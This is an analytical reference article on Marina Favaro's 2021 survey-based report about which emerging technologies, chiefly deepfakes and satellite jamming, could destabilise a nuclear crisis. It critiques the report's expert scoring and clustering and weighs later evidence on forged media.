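# Marina Favaro's "Weapons of Mass Distortion": which emerging technologies threaten nuclear stability

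## What the report set out to judge

*Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021) is a report by Marina Favaro on how new technologies could affect a nuclear crisis. Favaro wrote it as a consultant to the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, for officials who deal with nuclear policy in Britain and abroad. Favaro asked 61 experts about ten technologies. The most worrying were deepfakes (sound or video forged by machine learning to pass as real) and satellite jamming and spoofing, which drown out a signal or replace it with a false one. The experts rated both as likely to make a crisis more dangerous and as comparatively easy for the UK to adopt.

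### The trouble with "emerging technologies"

Favaro complains that governments talk about "emerging technologies" as though they were one danger. The phrase covers lasers, fake videos and missiles, which are at different stages of development, face different obstacles and would affect nuclear forces in different ways and at different times. A general warning about all of them therefore doesn't help a ministry decide where to spend its money. Favaro and Williams (2021) made the same point in written evidence to the UK Parliament that May, and added that much depends on how a technology is applied. For example, AI might feed a misunderstanding if used in nuclear command and control, but might prevent one if used in early warning or treaty verification.

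Favaro adapted a definition from NATO. A technology is "emerging" if people expect it to mature between 2020 and 2030 and it either is not yet widely used or has unclear effects on defence and security.

Critics called the term "emerging technologies" imprecise and even ahistorical. Engineers in Nazi Germany designed a hypersonic glide missile, the Silbervogel; automation has been reducing human control over the use of force since the 1970s; and "cyber" emerged long ago. Favaro conceded most of this in a July 2021 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability*. Favaro described the term as standing more for a community of experts and their literature than for a fixed set of inventions. Policymakers use the term, so anyone who hopes to influence them has to use it too.

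That is a fair defence of the word, but the definition still fits some of the ten technologies badly. Anti-satellite missiles date from 1959. Jamming and spoofing have existed for decades, and Favaro notes that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and even non-state groups can already do both. These technologies qualify, if at all, because their effects remain unclear. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, use a stricter definition centred on tools that armed forces have not yet fully fielded, and jamming would hardly meet it. This probably matters little to the results, because the experts had to judge what a technology would do in a crisis, and its age has little bearing on that.

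### Crisis stability

Favaro starts from a common definition, under which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. A mistaken belief is therefore enough to make a crisis unstable. The definition covers only first use motivated by fear, so it excludes a nuclear attack for the sake of conquest.

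An invented example shows how fear can give a state a reason to strike first. States A and B both keep their nuclear missiles in fixed silos. If neither fires, neither loses anything. If A fires first, it destroys most of B's missiles, and B uses the few that survive to destroy four of A's cities. If B fires first, A loses ten cities. A's leaders would much rather have peace than either outcome, but they think there is a probability *p* that B will attack if they wait. A can therefore expect to lose 10*p* cities by waiting and four by striking first. Once *p* passes 0.4, A expects to lose fewer cities by striking first, even though it wants nothing from B. B's leaders can make the same calculation, and because A's leaders know this, *p* rises further.

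New technology can change this calculation in two ways. A weapon that let A destroy nearly all of B's missiles might cut A's losses after striking first from four cities to one, and a *p* of just over 0.1 would then be enough to favor a first strike. Jamming a warning satellite or forging a video of B's president can raise *p* without destroying any missiles.

First-strike stability is a narrower idea that concerns only the forces themselves, such as how well silos withstand a hit, how accurate missiles are, and how many missiles interceptors can stop. Favaro follows the nuclear scholar James Acton in treating it as necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient. If both arsenals could survive any attack, A would lose as many cities by striking first as by waiting to be hit, so it would gain nothing by striking first, however afraid it was. But leaders act on what they believe about the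 forces, and those beliefs may be false. Favaro's working definition, which draws on a 1989 RAND study by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, therefore covers "emotion, uncertainty, miscalculation, misperception, or the posture of forces" as possible reasons to strike first. Anna Péczeli of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory makes much the same distinction when describing what arms control achieved. She says that limits on weapons removed the incentive for a disarming strike, while openness and lines of communication made surprise and miscalculation less likely.

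Favaro acknowledges that the psychological and political factors in the broader definition are harder to quantify and model than silos and warheads. This difficulty partly explains why the study relies on expert judgement.

Strategic stability is an even wider term, and specialists disagree on its meaning. Chyba (2020) includes both crisis stability and arms race stability, which roughly means that rivals do not drive each other to build more weapons. Trinkunas and Lin apply the term to rivals who deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Russia and China have their own definitions. Favaro chose crisis stability, which avoided most of this dispute but left arms races out of the scoring. For instance, Favaro mentions that Russia and China cite American missile defences as a reason to modernise their arsenals. Such effects build up over years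 of peace, and the experts had no question on which to record them.

### What the question leaves out

Favaro asked which technologies could make an existing crisis worse, not which might start one. This distinction follows from the meaning of "stability". Favaro cites the scholar Aaron Miles, who holds that a stable system may still have frequent crises, as long as nothing in the system itself makes them worse. A cyberattack on a power grid should therefore score low if it would be very likely to start a confrontation but unlikely to push it towards nuclear use.

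King's College London's own publicity blurred what the report set out to judge. Its launch announcement of 2 June 2021, *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation*, contains a warning that conflicts "could arise between competing states in sudden and unconventional ways". The survey collected no evidence on how conflicts begin.

The imagined crisis is between the UK and an unnamed state that also has nuclear weapons, since otherwise there would be no first strike to fear. When the experts judged how easily a state could adopt each technology, they considered only the UK. Favaro suggests that what is feasible for the UK is also feasible for NATO, and that companies elsewhere can do what British companies can. This inference is weaker for an opponent with different laws, budgets and scruples, and in a real crisis a British prime minister would worry more about the opponent's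 jamming and forgery than about Britain's own. The study also doesn't account for defences that states might develop later.

The report covers a ten-year period, more than half of which has now passed. Four of the ten technologies depend on AI in some way, and Favaro warned that scoring them means forecasting what AI will be able to do a decade later.

The experts scored each technology alone. Favaro expected the most disruptive effects to come from combinations, especially those that pair technologies that corrupt information with technologies that shorten the time for a decision. For example, jamming a warning satellite is much more dangerous when the other side has missiles that could arrive within minutes. No score in the study captures this difference.

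### Why Britain and the NPT

Favaro chose the UK partly to keep the project small enough to do well. The UK was also a good example for studying risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. It has nuclear weapons, campaigns for such measures, and has worked with states without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, on ways to verify disarmament.

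In March 2021 the British government made the subject topical by publishing the Integrated Review, its statement of security, defence and foreign policy. Britain had planned to reduce its ceiling to 180 nuclear warheads by the mid-2020s, but the government now set a cap of 260, citing a "developing range of technological and doctrinal threats". It also qualified its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It reserved the right to review that promise if weapons of mass destruction, or emerging technologies "that could have a comparable impact", made this necessary. Officials later said that they were not considering nuclear weapons as a deterrent to cyberattacks, but they did not say which technologies they had in mind. Favaro saw this as the habit of lumping emerging technologies together, now affecting decisions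 about warheads. The Review did not prompt the survey, however, since the experts had finished scoring in early February.

Favaro's discussion of the NPT built on earlier work at the same centre. The treaty's 191 parties, which include the UK, meet periodically at review conferences. Williams (2020), in *Remaining relevant*, argued that the treaty would become irrelevant if its members kept ignoring emerging technologies, and gave three reasons why they had ignored them: members were preoccupied with other disputes, including those over the new treaty banning nuclear weapons and the collapse of older arms-control agreements; members both with and without nuclear weapons were reluctant to discuss anything non-nuclear; and the treaty's procedures adapt slowly. Favaro adopted this argument and presented the study as something members could use at the next review conference, then due in 2021.

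### From 21 technologies to ten

Favaro had tried the method once before, on a smaller scale. In June 2020 ten experts scored a set of mostly cyber and space technologies in a pilot study, which Favaro described that October in *Strategic Upheaval, Overhyped, or Something in Between* (2020), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The method was STREAM, a RAND technique in which experts score unlike technologies on common criteria. Favaro combined five measures: how mature a technology was, how fast it was developing, how much it added to a state's capabilities, how easily an opponent could counter it, and how far it would make a crisis less stable. Simple addition put five technologies on top:

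- offensive cyberattacks that use AI
- hypersonic missiles
- satellites that manoeuvre close to other satellites
- anti-satellite missiles
- satellite jamming

Deepfakes were not among the five. Their absence means little, because the pilot covered strategic stability in general, and Favaro warned that other measures applied to the same data could give a different order. The pilot was better designed than the larger study in one respect. To estimate the speed of development, it compared the barriers facing the UK and its allies with those facing their adversaries, a comparison the larger study dropped.

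The pilot also gave Favaro some reason to doubt the experts' judgement. They could decline to score any technology they did not know well, yet all ten scored hypersonic missiles, perhaps the most heavily publicised technology in the set. Favaro took this as a sign of hype and suspected that a panel of missile engineers might have been less impressed.

The interviews and reading for the pilot had produced 21 candidates. To shorten the list, Favaro used four categories of non-nuclear technology from Acton (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technological Leadership*. They are precise non-nuclear munitions, non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and give orders), interceptors against nuclear missiles, and capabilities for gathering information. Favaro then added a fifth,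 "wormhole escalation", from the analyst Rebecca Hersman, for technologies that might make a crisis jump to a higher level instead of climbing there step by step. In November 2020 a group of specialists spent 90 minutes looking for faults in the design, and after that workshop Favaro merged some entries and cut others. Ten remained:

- **AI-powered cyber operations:** software that writes convincing phishing emails, hunts for weak points in networks or defends against such attacks.
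- **AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance:** programs that sift more sensor data than human analysts can.
- **Deepfake technology:** forged audio and video of real people.
- **Directed energy weapons:** lasers, microwaves and particle beams, chiefly of interest for shooting down drones and missiles.
- **Hypersonic missiles:** weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can often manoeuvre on the way.
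- **Kinetic anti-satellite capabilities:** missiles launched from Earth that destroy a satellite by physical force.
- **Rendezvous and proximity operations:** satellites that approach or touch others, to repair and refuel them or to disable them.
- **Satellite jamming and spoofing:** interference with satellite signals, or false signals in their place.
- **Small satellites for surveillance:** large constellations in low orbit that can watch the ground continuously.
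- **Swarm robotics:** groups of robots that coordinate among themselves without central control.

The ten technologies include all five that ranked highest in the pilot. Favaro does not list which category each technology falls under, but most are easy to place. Hypersonic missiles are precise munitions, directed energy weapons are interceptors, and small satellites gather information. Deepfakes do not fit neatly into any of Acton's four categories, unless a forgery planted in an intelligence feed counts as an attack on NC3. They were most likely included under the category Favaro added. If so, half of the report's headline finding depends on that addition. Quantum computing, AI for missile defence and cyberattacks on biotechnology were in the pilot but do not appear under those names among the ten, so the 61 experts had no chance to rank them.

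## How experts scored and grouped ten technologies

Steven Popper and colleagues at RAND developed STREAM in 2013 for transport planning, and researchers later used it on security and defence questions. In a talk just before the report came out, Favaro described the problem that STREAM addresses as the policy equivalent of comparing apples with oranges.

### Fourteen questions

The respondents answered up to 14 questions about each technology they chose to score. Five main questions dealt with its effect on the imagined crisis:

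- Could it deliver a disarming first strike, or help to deliver one?
- How far could it strengthen or erode NC3?
- How far could it increase or reduce decision-making time and situational awareness?
- How far could it increase misinformation or disinformation?
- How far do credible defences exist against an attack that uses it?

Three follow-up questions depended on the answer to the first. Experts who answered yes judged how completely the technology could remove an adversary's ability to retaliate, and whether it would make the adversary more likely to launch first. Experts who answered no judged how likely its use was to provoke a nuclear response. For the other six questions, experts judged how mature the technology was in the UK and how far budgets, training, regulation, ethics and law, and engineering might hold back its adoption there.

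Favaro found the respondents through her own and colleagues' contacts and collected their answers between 11 January and 5 February 2021. Of the respondents, 58% placed themselves in the policy community and 42% in science and technology. She asked them to score only technologies they knew well, and they scored an average of 3.8 technologies each. That makes about 232 sets of scores, an average of roughly 23 per technology. The number probably varied between technologies because respondents chose which ones to score, but she gives no count for each.

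Favaro then converted the answers to common scales, reversing some so that a high number always meant a more dangerous or more feasible technology. The impact score is a simple average of the five main questions, and the feasibility score is a simple average of the five barriers. She left out the follow-ups because they overlapped with the first-strike question. That is statistically reasonable, but it removed the question closest to the definition of crisis stability, which asked whether an adversary would be more likely to launch first. Three of the five remaining questions are about information or communications.

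Favaro's account of the method doesn't make clear how the first-strike answer counted toward the impact score. According to a footnote, yes-or-no answers were scored from 0 to 1 and all others from 1 to 5. If the first-strike answer was averaged on that scale, it could move a technology's impact score by only 0.2, while the misinformation answer could move it by 0.8. This is unlikely, because anti-satellite missiles, which have an impact score of 3.84, would then have needed an average of at least 4.55 out of 5 on the other four questions, including the one on misinformation. Favaro probably rescaled the first-strike answer or left it out.

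### What puts deepfakes and jamming first

The table gives the averages in order of impact, with the cluster to which each technology later went.

| Technology | Impact | Feasibility for the UK | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic anti-satellite capabilities | 3.84 | 2.68 | Compress |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 | Distort |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 | Compress |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 | Distort |
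| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 | Compress |
| Rendezvous and proximity operations | 3.58 | 3.29 | Compress |
| Swarm robotics | 3.20 | 3.23 | Compress |
| Directed energy weapons | 2.83 | 3.41 | Thwart |
| AI for surveillance and reconnaissance | 2.75 | 3.74 | Illuminate |
| Small satellites for surveillance | 2.44 | 4.29 | Illuminate |

The "impact" score measures danger. Two of the questions allowed for good effects as well as bad, so a low score can mean that experts expected a technology to help in a crisis, as they did with small satellites.

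If the report had ranked the technologies by impact alone, its headline would have been different. Anti-satellite weapons come first on impact and deepfakes fourth, 0.02 points below hypersonic missiles and 0.02 above AI-powered cyber operations. Gaps that small mean very little with about 23 ratings per technology. Favaro prints no standard errors, but if experts' scores for each technology had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the difference between two technologies' averages would be about 0.18, nine times the gap between deepfakes and hypersonic missiles.

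Feasibility separates the *distort* technologies from the others near the top, but those others were scored for the UK and might be more feasible for an adversary. Anti-satellite missiles have the lowest feasibility score of all, yet Russia, China, the United States and India have all tested them successfully. AI-powered cyber operations lost points partly because training needs and the law of armed conflict might restrain Britain. The high feasibility of jamming and forgery would probably hold for almost any state, because the equipment and software are cheap and widespread.

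The misinformation question also raises deepfakes' average, because deepfakes are made to produce false information and so score high on it almost by definition. Favaro does not print scores for individual questions, so the effect can only be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose that all five impact questions ran from 1 to 5, and that deepfakes scored 5 on misinformation while hypersonic missiles scored 2. Over the other four questions, deepfakes would then average 3.39 and hypersonic missiles 4.16. Misinformation may well be dangerous in a crisis, but weighting the questions equally counts it as much as damage to NC3.

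### From scores to clusters

Favaro grouped the technologies with k-means clustering, a standard machine-learning method, instead of simply ranking them. Two technologies can have the same average score for different reasons, one because it threatens missile silos and the other because it spreads lies, and they would then need different remedies. The method treats each technology as a point whose coordinates are its scores on the separate questions, and groups points that lie close together.

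Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. A program picks *k* of the points at random as starting centres and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the assigning and moving until no point changes cluster. The aim is to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, the total of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. The procedure does not always find the best grouping, and different starting centres can lead to different results.

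More clusters always allow a tighter fit, so analysts usually stop adding them when another would bring little improvement. Favaro settled on four by this rule. Because the program only grouped the technologies, she named the clusters and worked out the reasons for them afterwards, with help from a video call with seven of the respondents on 4 March 2021.

Favaro is too pessimistic when she calls the algorithm a "black box" and says it is impossible to know why it grouped the technologies as it did. The centre of a k-means cluster is a list of average scores, one for each question. Publishing the four lists would have shown which questions separated *distort* from *compress*.

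### Compress, thwart and illuminate

The *compress* technologies are supposed to speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Experts rated one of them, hypersonic missiles, the most likely of the ten technologies to cut decision time, and the most likely to enable a disarming first strike or provoke a nuclear response. A state under attack might also be unable to tell whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Yet experts told Favaro that hypersonic missiles were overhyped, and she cites the researchers Cameron Tracy and David Wright, who see few meaningful advantages over existing ballistic missiles.

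The other four technologies in the cluster work in different ways. Anti-satellite missiles could destroy the sensors that warn of an attack, which gives a state a reason to act before it loses them. A satellite's owner may have little time to work out whether another satellite is approaching to repair it or attack it. AI-powered cyberattacks and robot swarms can act faster than human commanders can follow. The common fear is that a state will have to use its nuclear weapons or lose them, but Favaro concedes that the cluster is too varied for a single explanation.

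The *Thwart* group contains only directed energy weapons. Favaro writes that experts thought their main effect on a crisis would be to "prevent or blunt a nuclear attack", but no survey question measured this. The nearest question was about defences that could "prevent or blunt an attack using this technology". For lasers, this covers whether anyone can stop the laser rather than whether it can stop a missile. Given the similar wording, Favaro may have read the answers the wrong way round, or she may have relied on written comments in which experts called these weapons more defensive than offensive.

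Laser weapons could plausibly affect nuclear stability. Lasers on aircraft or drones might one day hit ballistic missiles soon after launch, which could deter an attack. They could also make a first strike more attractive, because a state that had destroyed most of its enemy's missiles could use lasers to stop the rest. An enemy that expected this would have a reason to fire early. Bad weather, heavy power demands and the need to hold a beam on a moving target limit such weapons.

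The *illuminate* technologies, small satellites and AI for surveillance, give leaders more and better information, although each satellite passes over a given area only briefly. If leaders can see that the other side is not preparing to attack, they have less reason to strike first. Experts were generally optimistic about both but thought that either could do harm. AI may introduce errors that its operators can't see, and an adversary may feed it false data.

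One survey question suited this cluster badly because it combined decision time and situational awareness. An expert who thought a technology would give leaders a clearer picture but less time had no good way to answer.

### Do the clusters hold up?

The following calculation is this reference's own and uses only the two averages in the table. The *distort* cluster is centred on 3.73 for impact and 3.65 for feasibility. Each of its two members lies 0.02 from the centre on impact and 0.03 on feasibility, so the cluster's sum of squares is 2 × (0.0004 + 0.0009), or 0.0026. The sum is 0.51 for *compress*, a much looser cluster, 0.20 for *illuminate*, and zero for *thwart*, which has only one member. The total is about 0.72.

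Another division into four fits these averages considerably better, with a total of about 0.47:

- small satellites alone
- directed energy weapons, swarm robotics and AI for surveillance
- hypersonic missiles, proximity operations, jamming and spoofing, and deepfakes
- AI-powered cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons

This version has no *distort* cluster. A smaller change also improves the fit. Swarm robotics is slightly nearer to directed energy weapons than to the centre of *compress*, and grouping it with them lowers the total from 0.72 to 0.57.

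The report's grouping may still be sound, because Favaro clustered on the scores for separate questions, where deepfakes and jamming may be much more like each other than like a hypersonic missile. She also acknowledged that the averages alone allow many reasonable groupings. But the report does not print the question-level scores, so a reader can't repeat the clustering or see how close the second-best grouping was.

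To further support the grouping, Favaro compared the technologies two at a time with t-tests, which show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Every pair from different clusters differed at the 5% level. Deepfakes and proximity operations had the weakest result, with a p-value of 0.018, and all the others were below 0.01. The clusters' combined scores also differed from one another.

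K-means groups scores by similarity, so a test for differences between the resulting clusters is likely to find some whether or not real groups exist. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) describes the resulting rate of false positives as "extremely inflated". Chen and Witten demonstrated the problem for k-means by drawing 100 random points from a single population, splitting them into three clusters and running an ordinary test for a difference between clusters. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test produced false positives far too often.

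Holding back some of the data does not solve this problem, because the analyst must still use the held-back points to assign them to clusters. Chen and Witten instead calculate how surprising a difference is among only those data sets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (Yun and He, 2024) extends the method to several pairs of clusters, which is closer to Favaro's case because her four clusters make six pairs. Most of this work appeared after her report, and she mentions no such correction.

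Favaro clustered technologies and then tested ratings from individual experts, whereas the statistical papers cover tests on the same points that the algorithm clustered. Her tests can therefore be fair evidence that experts saw one technology differently from another, but they can't show that the ten fall into four natural groups. If the technologies were spread evenly along a line, an analyst could cut the line anywhere and, with enough ratings, still find significant differences between the resulting groups.

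It is also unclear which scores Favaro compared. They were almost certainly not the impact averages, because deepfakes and hypersonic missiles are in different clusters but their averages differ by only 0.02 points. Technologies from different clusters form 33 pairs, and a standard correction for that many tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0015. The difference between deepfakes and proximity operations clearly does not meet that threshold.

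### Other expert surveys

Favaro acknowledged weaknesses beyond the neglect of combinations and of an adversary's responses. Hype, which she had suspected in the pilot, could raise a technology's score or lead more experts to score it, and recruiting experts through contacts risked collecting the views of only one community. She defended expert surveys by citing Stephen Meyer's 1984 study of nuclear proliferation, in which experts' answers to specific questions contradicted the accepted view that technology drives states to build the bomb.

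*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022) reports a larger exercise, run at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, that still had some of these problems. In autumn 2021, 30 experts each scored at least five of 12 technologies, with 54 questions on each technology. The questions on stability concerned the United States, Russia and China, and the forecasts ran to 2040. This time the experts scored good and bad effects separately and answered separate questions about decision time.

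The study scored deepfakes as part of "AI for information warfare", a category that also covered the use of AI to detect and counter them, so they have no score of their own. Experts placed this category among the four most destabilising in a crisis, along with anti-satellite capabilities, directed energy weapons and hypersonic weapons. They added that states were more likely to combine AI-enabled information warfare with a cyberattack or physical strike than to use it alone. Jamming and spoofing had no category of their own, so *distort* could not have reappeared as a cluster.

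K-means produced five clusters this time, and those four technologies formed the most worrying one. This was a large change for directed energy weapons, which the 2021 panel had given the third-lowest impact score. The new panel was thinking of lasers that could blind warning satellites or defend against an enemy's retaliation after a first strike. The different countries and longer horizon may explain some of the change, but the change also suggests that the "lower impact" label depended heavily on who answered and what they had in mind. The *illuminate* finding held up better. Experts again expected AI for command and surveillance to make a crisis more stable on balance, although the algorithm grouped it with AI weapons and AI cyber operations.

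Favaro and colleagues checked their clusters with two standard measures of how compact and well separated groups are. They also noted, as the 2021 report had not, that distances between points tend to become alike when there are more questions than technologies, which makes clusters harder to distinguish. They had 48 numerical scores for each of 12 technologies, and checked that the distances still varied. The 2021 study, with 14 questions and ten technologies, may have had the same problem on a smaller scale.

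All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America. Jamie Withorne argues in Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* that surveys like this can be self-reinforcing. Experts who have mostly read about new technologies as dangers will rate them as dangerous, and their ratings add to the literature that the next panel reads. Favaro and colleagues had acknowledged the underlying bias, the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind.

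Onderco and Zutt's 2021 article, *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, drew on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. They too concluded that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk, but also saw possible benefits. According to VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, they had presented their findings at a webinar in October 2020, so their result did not depend on Favaro's. It supports the general concern about new technologies, and the idea behind *illuminate* that some of them might help, but not Favaro's particular ranking.

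*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), a more recent paper from outside the nuclear field, reports threat ratings by 54 experts. They gave video deepfakes the highest average score in politics, 6.31 out of 7, but rated AI-generated text highest in health. The ratings therefore depend on the setting, and a nuclear crisis differs from both politics and health.

Past forecasts are another reason for caution about the *distort* cluster in particular. Favaro and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020. The predictions were fairly accurate overall, but less accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects.

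## Could false information push a crisis towards nuclear use?

Favaro also has an argument for putting *distort* first that doesn't depend on the scores. Over a few pages she makes five claims, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. Convincing fakes and false satellite signals are cheap and easy to produce.
2. They can reach leaders through social media and messaging apps, through blackmail of officials who handle secrets, or through corrupted intelligence feeds.
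3. They mislead people or make them distrust information in general.
4. Leaders who assume that their intelligence is compromised may end up "striking blindly, and potentially first".
5. Escalation may then skip levels, which makes it hard to predict or stop.

The last claim is about wormhole escalation, an idea Favaro borrowed from Rebecca Hersman. Hersman worried that states might move suddenly and unintentionally from hostility short of open war to a strategic conflict. In 1965, Herman Kahn had instead pictured escalation as a ladder on which states can stop at any rung.

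Favaro concedes that a technology's impact depends less on its technical features than on how far it amplifies scepticism that people already feel. If so, the same forgery could be harmless between two governments that talk to each other but dangerous between two that don't. This matters more than she seems to allow, because a score for the technology alone can't capture that difference.

### How convincing the fakes are

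In 2021, Favaro cited Zao, a phone app that made fake videos in seconds, as an example of easy forgery. In January 2023, Byman, Gao and colleagues warned in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any party to a war could forge realistic audio and video of the other side's leaders.

People are bad at spotting such forgeries. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people tell fakes from real material and found an overall accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Software also has trouble with fakes that have circulated online. When Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on a collection of these in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic test sets. Commercial detectors did better,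 but not as well as human forensic analysts.

The claim about cheap fakes has therefore grown stronger since 2021. But a government can check a video by telephoning the person who appears in it or by looking for any troop movements the speaker announces. Wilde (2025) accepts that fakes have become easier to make and harder to spot, but argues that institutions can still serve as a safeguard.

### How a fake could reach a leader

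In the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) describes how a public deepfake could affect a nuclear decision. When American sensors detect a possible attack, officials try to confirm it from secret sources and from open ones, including foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A forged video could therefore seem to confirm a false alarm. A president might also see the forgery before any analyst does. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump views deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them, and that US law lets a president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

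Forgers have also approached officials directly. According to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*, in 2025 someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from his counterparts. American officials said the attempts failed. There is less evidence for Favaro's blackmail route, since she gives no case in which a forgery compromised someone with access to nuclear secrets.

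A forgery inside a classified feed would be worse than any of these, because officials use such feeds to expose public fakes. But it would be much harder to plant. Trinkunas and Lin note that hard-wired warning systems, kept apart from other networks and run by people, worked well throughout the Cold War.

Lin sees more danger in the discussion around those systems. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), he warns that language models let far more people produce false content and reduce the skill needed to do so. He writes that such content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often more than traditional intelligence does. He sets out three scenarios to show how this could lead to escalation, but Drollette (2026) notes in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that they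 are hypothetical.

A similar distinction applies to satellite interference, because GPS is much easier to disrupt than missile-warning satellites. GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a cheap transmitter near a receiver can drown them out without touching the satellite. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust and send the data over military links. An attacker would need far more skill and equipment to dazzle the sensor or defeat those links. Favaro's examples of easy interference, a British survey drone that crashed into a house in 2019 and jammers for sale online, both concern GPS. But the consequence she fears most, that a state can't tell whether an attack is under way, concerns warning satellites. Jamming and spoofing may therefore be rated highly feasible because of GPS interference, and high-impact because of interference with warning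 satellites.

### Deceived or merely doubtful

Favaro cites an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) on how deepfakes affect trust. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a forged video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some people saw short clips with no sign of the forgery, and others saw the full video, which reveals it. When asked whether Obama had ever said such a thing, 16% believed he had, 33% were unsure and 51% did not believe it. The short clips left about 36% of viewers unsure, compared with about 28% for the full video. People who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

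Later studies found more deception. In Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), nearly half of an American sample believed in political scandals that never happened, and headlines or audio deceived people about as well as deepfake videos. Exposing a fake may not undo its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people forged video confessions to wrongdoing, and some who accepted a warning that the video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt.

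People also come to doubt real material. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) examined tweets about deepfakes in the Ukraine war and found that much of the misinformation was people calling real videos fake. *Information battleground*, which draws on a December 2020 survey in Ukraine, supports Favaro's concession about existing attitudes. It links belief in false news about an adversary to how strongly people see themselves as in conflict with that adversary, and that sense of conflict would be strongest in a nuclear crisis.

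These people were all members of the public with nothing at stake. An official has staff, secret sources and a duty to check the information, but also has less time and more to fear.

### Does distrust lead to a first strike?

This is the weakest step in the argument, because distrust can make a first strike either more or less likely. In the earlier invented example, state A does better by striking first once it puts the chance of an attack by state B above 0.4. Suppose A starts at 0.1. Its intelligence reports preparations for an attack 90% of the time when B is making them, and 5% of the time when B is not. A report should then raise A's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67, which favours a first strike. If A trusts reports less because it knows that forgeries have raised the rate of false ones to 30%, the same report should raise its estimate only to 0.25, which is too low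 to favour a first strike.

Distrusting intelligence does harm when the intelligence is reassuring. If A puts the chance of attack at 0.5 and a source it considers reliable reports no preparations, its estimate falls to about 0.1. But if A thinks the source is worthless, its estimate stays at 0.5 and it has a reason to strike. In this model, a leader strikes "blindly" only if the leader's fear of attack was high before anyone corrupted the information.

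Blinding a warning satellite is different, because the outage is evidence of an attack. If satellites go dark before 80% of attacks and 10% of the time otherwise, an outage raises A's estimate from 0.1 to 0.47. If outages happen half the time even without an attack, it rises only to 0.15. This may explain why governments have tolerated frequent GPS interference around the Baltic without treating it as the start of a nuclear attack.

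In the best-known nuclear false alarm, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because five missiles seemed too few and radar had detected nothing, according to *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's distrust of the system prevented a disaster, but one officer's judgement is weak evidence that others would also doubt a false warning. Someone faking an attack who could also deceive the radar would have removed one of his reasons for doubt.

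*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players acted as leaders in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's NC3, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Fear about their own systems gave players no immediate incentive for a nuclear first strike. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy, because confidence in the hack encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability did encourage teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which could lead to accidental use. The game covered cyberattacks, not deepfakes, but it tested much the same fear that Favaro describes, and the result counts against her argument.

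The risk also depends on how a country bases its nuclear weapons. Britain carries all of its weapons on submarines and always keeps one on patrol, where an enemy would struggle to find it. A prime minister who trusted no intelligence could still wait and retaliate later. "Striking blindly, and potentially first" therefore does not fit Britain, the country in Favaro's study, very well. It is more plausible for a state whose missiles sit in known silos.

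Deception can even make a first strike less attractive. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a state could protect its mobile missiles by spoofing the surveillance systems an enemy would need to find them. The enemy could then no longer count on destroying the missiles. Under Favaro's misinformation question, such deception would have counted as a danger.

### What happened in real crises

In March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Kremlin supporters circulated a forged video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, urging the army to surrender, as DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) records. Hackers also put the message on a Ukrainian television channel. The forgery was crude, the government had warned people to expect one, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. There is no sign that any unit surrendered because of it.

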